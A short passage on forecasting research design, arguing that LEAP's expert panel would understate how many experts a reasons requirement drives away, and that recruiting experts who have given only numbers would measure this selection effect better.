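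Running the experiment on LEAP's panel would probably miss many of the experts whom a requirement would drive away, because its members have already agreed to join a panel that collects reasons. In Chang's tournament, retention was lower among forecasters judged on their process, even though they had all volunteered. LEAP does have the advantage of questioning the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) praises because it lets researchers follow individual changes of mind. But to measure the selection effect properly, researchers should recruit experts who have so far given only a number.
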